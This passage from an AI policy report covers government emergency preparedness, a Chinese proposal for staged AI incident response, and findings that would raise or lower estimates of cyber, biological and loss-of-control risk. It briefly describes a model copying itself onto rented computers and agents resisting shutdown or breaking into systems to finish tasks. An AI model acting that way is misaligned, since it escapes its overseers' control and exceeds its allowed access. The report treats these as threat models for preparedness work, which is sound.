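Mengesha and colleagues want governments to prepare abilities that would help in many kinds of crises. They wrote scenarios involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the concentration of power. For each one, they asked whether a given government ability would help, whether officials could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it.

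In one scenario, an unreleased model copies itself onto rented computers. Even without knowing how likely this is, a government can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and whether that agency could legally make the computers' owners cut the model off. If nobody can answer, the government has found a gap in its preparations.

The team's pilot suggested that governments should first choose a lead agency for each type of crisis and build relationships with AI companies and allies. These steps cost little and were useful under nearly every strategy the team considered. The pilot also suggested that officials could improvise more of the response to a biological attack or cyberattack than to a loss of control. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 abilities the team assessed, so one missing ability might ruin the response.

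These results are tentative, because the team rated only 13 of 65 abilities and did the rating itself. The method also leaves out triggers, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. A government could use it to decide that it needs a way to cut off computing power, but not to decide when to cut it off. General preparation and triggers therefore work best together.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed several steps for the US government, including regular interviews with AI company staff, emergency drills and a hotline with trained experts. Such a hotline might have shortened the delay after the Medicare breach, which OpenAI reported to an inbox for public tips.

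Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only after a crisis. If so, countries should agree on draft rules and contacts beforehand, because frightened governments with no plan may choose badly.

### A proposal for China

China already treats AI as a possible source of emergencies. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Its general system for emergencies has four phases, and Zhang and colleagues propose measures for each:

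| Phase | Proposed measures for AI |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Companies set capability thresholds and plan safeguards for each one |
| Monitoring and early warning | Companies test models regularly and watch for suspicious use |
| Response and rescue | Companies restrict dangerous models and report to the authorities |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigators find out what went wrong without seeking to punish anyone, and companies update their plans |

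Chinese companies must already register many public AI services and pass a security assessment before launch. The assessment covers 31 risks, but most are issues such as banned content, discrimination and privacy. Zhang and colleagues propose also requiring a frontier safety policy and tests for catastrophic risks.

China could do this more easily than the United States because its regulators can already refuse a launch. However, a check at launch would still miss escapes during testing. Zhang and colleagues admit that safety policies work best for dangers people can foresee and measure, and depend on companies testing themselves honestly. In a survey they cite, only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of their risk evaluations.

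### Findings that would change the assessment

How far a result should change someone's mind depends on how likely that result would have been if they were wrong. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that current models double a beginner's odds of completing the laboratory work needed to make a virus. A new trial as weak as Hong's would have a 36% chance of detecting that effect. If it detected no effect, their estimate should fall only to about 22%. If a larger trial with an 80% chance of detection found no effect, their estimate should fall from 30% to about 8%.

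Failed hacking attempts are also reassuring only if there are enough of them. If a model failed all 12 of its attacks on a network with active defenders, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%. At Astra's cost of $168 per attempt, a criminal might accept those odds. A hundred failures with no successes would lower the upper limit to about 3%, though only for networks like the one tested.

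The test against active defenders should be among the easiest to run. AISI already has the network and access to the models, so it mainly needs a professional security team. Measuring how often agents misbehave is harder, but governments could require companies to keep a common count of incidents without first deciding whether AI is an emergency.

| Risk | Finding | Effect on the assessment | Who could produce it | Evidence in December 2026 |
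|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Models take over well-protected networks despite an active security team | Raise | AISI, with professional defenders | Missing |
| Cyber | Attacks fail against active defenders in at least 100 runs across several networks | Lower | AISI, with professional defenders | Missing |
| Cyber | Losses from AI-assisted attacks rise sharply | Raise | Police, insurers and the NCSC | Partial: the NCSC reports more attacks, but not how much damage they do |
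| Biology | Beginners with current models complete laboratory tasks much more often | Raise | Independent researchers, with access to models and a laboratory | Missing: the best trial used models from mid-2025 |
| Biology | A large trial of current models finds no effect | Lower | Independent researchers, with access to models and a laboratory | Missing |
| Biology | AI greatly helps experts with the later stages of making a weapon | Raise | Governments, in secure laboratories | Missing from the public record |
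| Loss of control | Agents in ordinary use resist shutdown or pursue a destructive goal that nobody gave them | Raise | AI companies and METR | Partial: agents have broken into real systems, but mostly to complete tasks |
| Loss of control | Serious misbehaviour per million ordinary tasks falls over several generations of models | Lower | AI companies, using a shared definition | Missing |
| Loss of control | AI research runs at well over twice its earlier pace at several companies | Raise | METR or other evaluators with inside access | Partial: METR found roughly a doubling at one company |
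| Loss of control | The longest time horizon in April 2027 is below 56 hours, so growth has fallen below its long-run rate | Lower | METR, with harder tasks | Not yet due |
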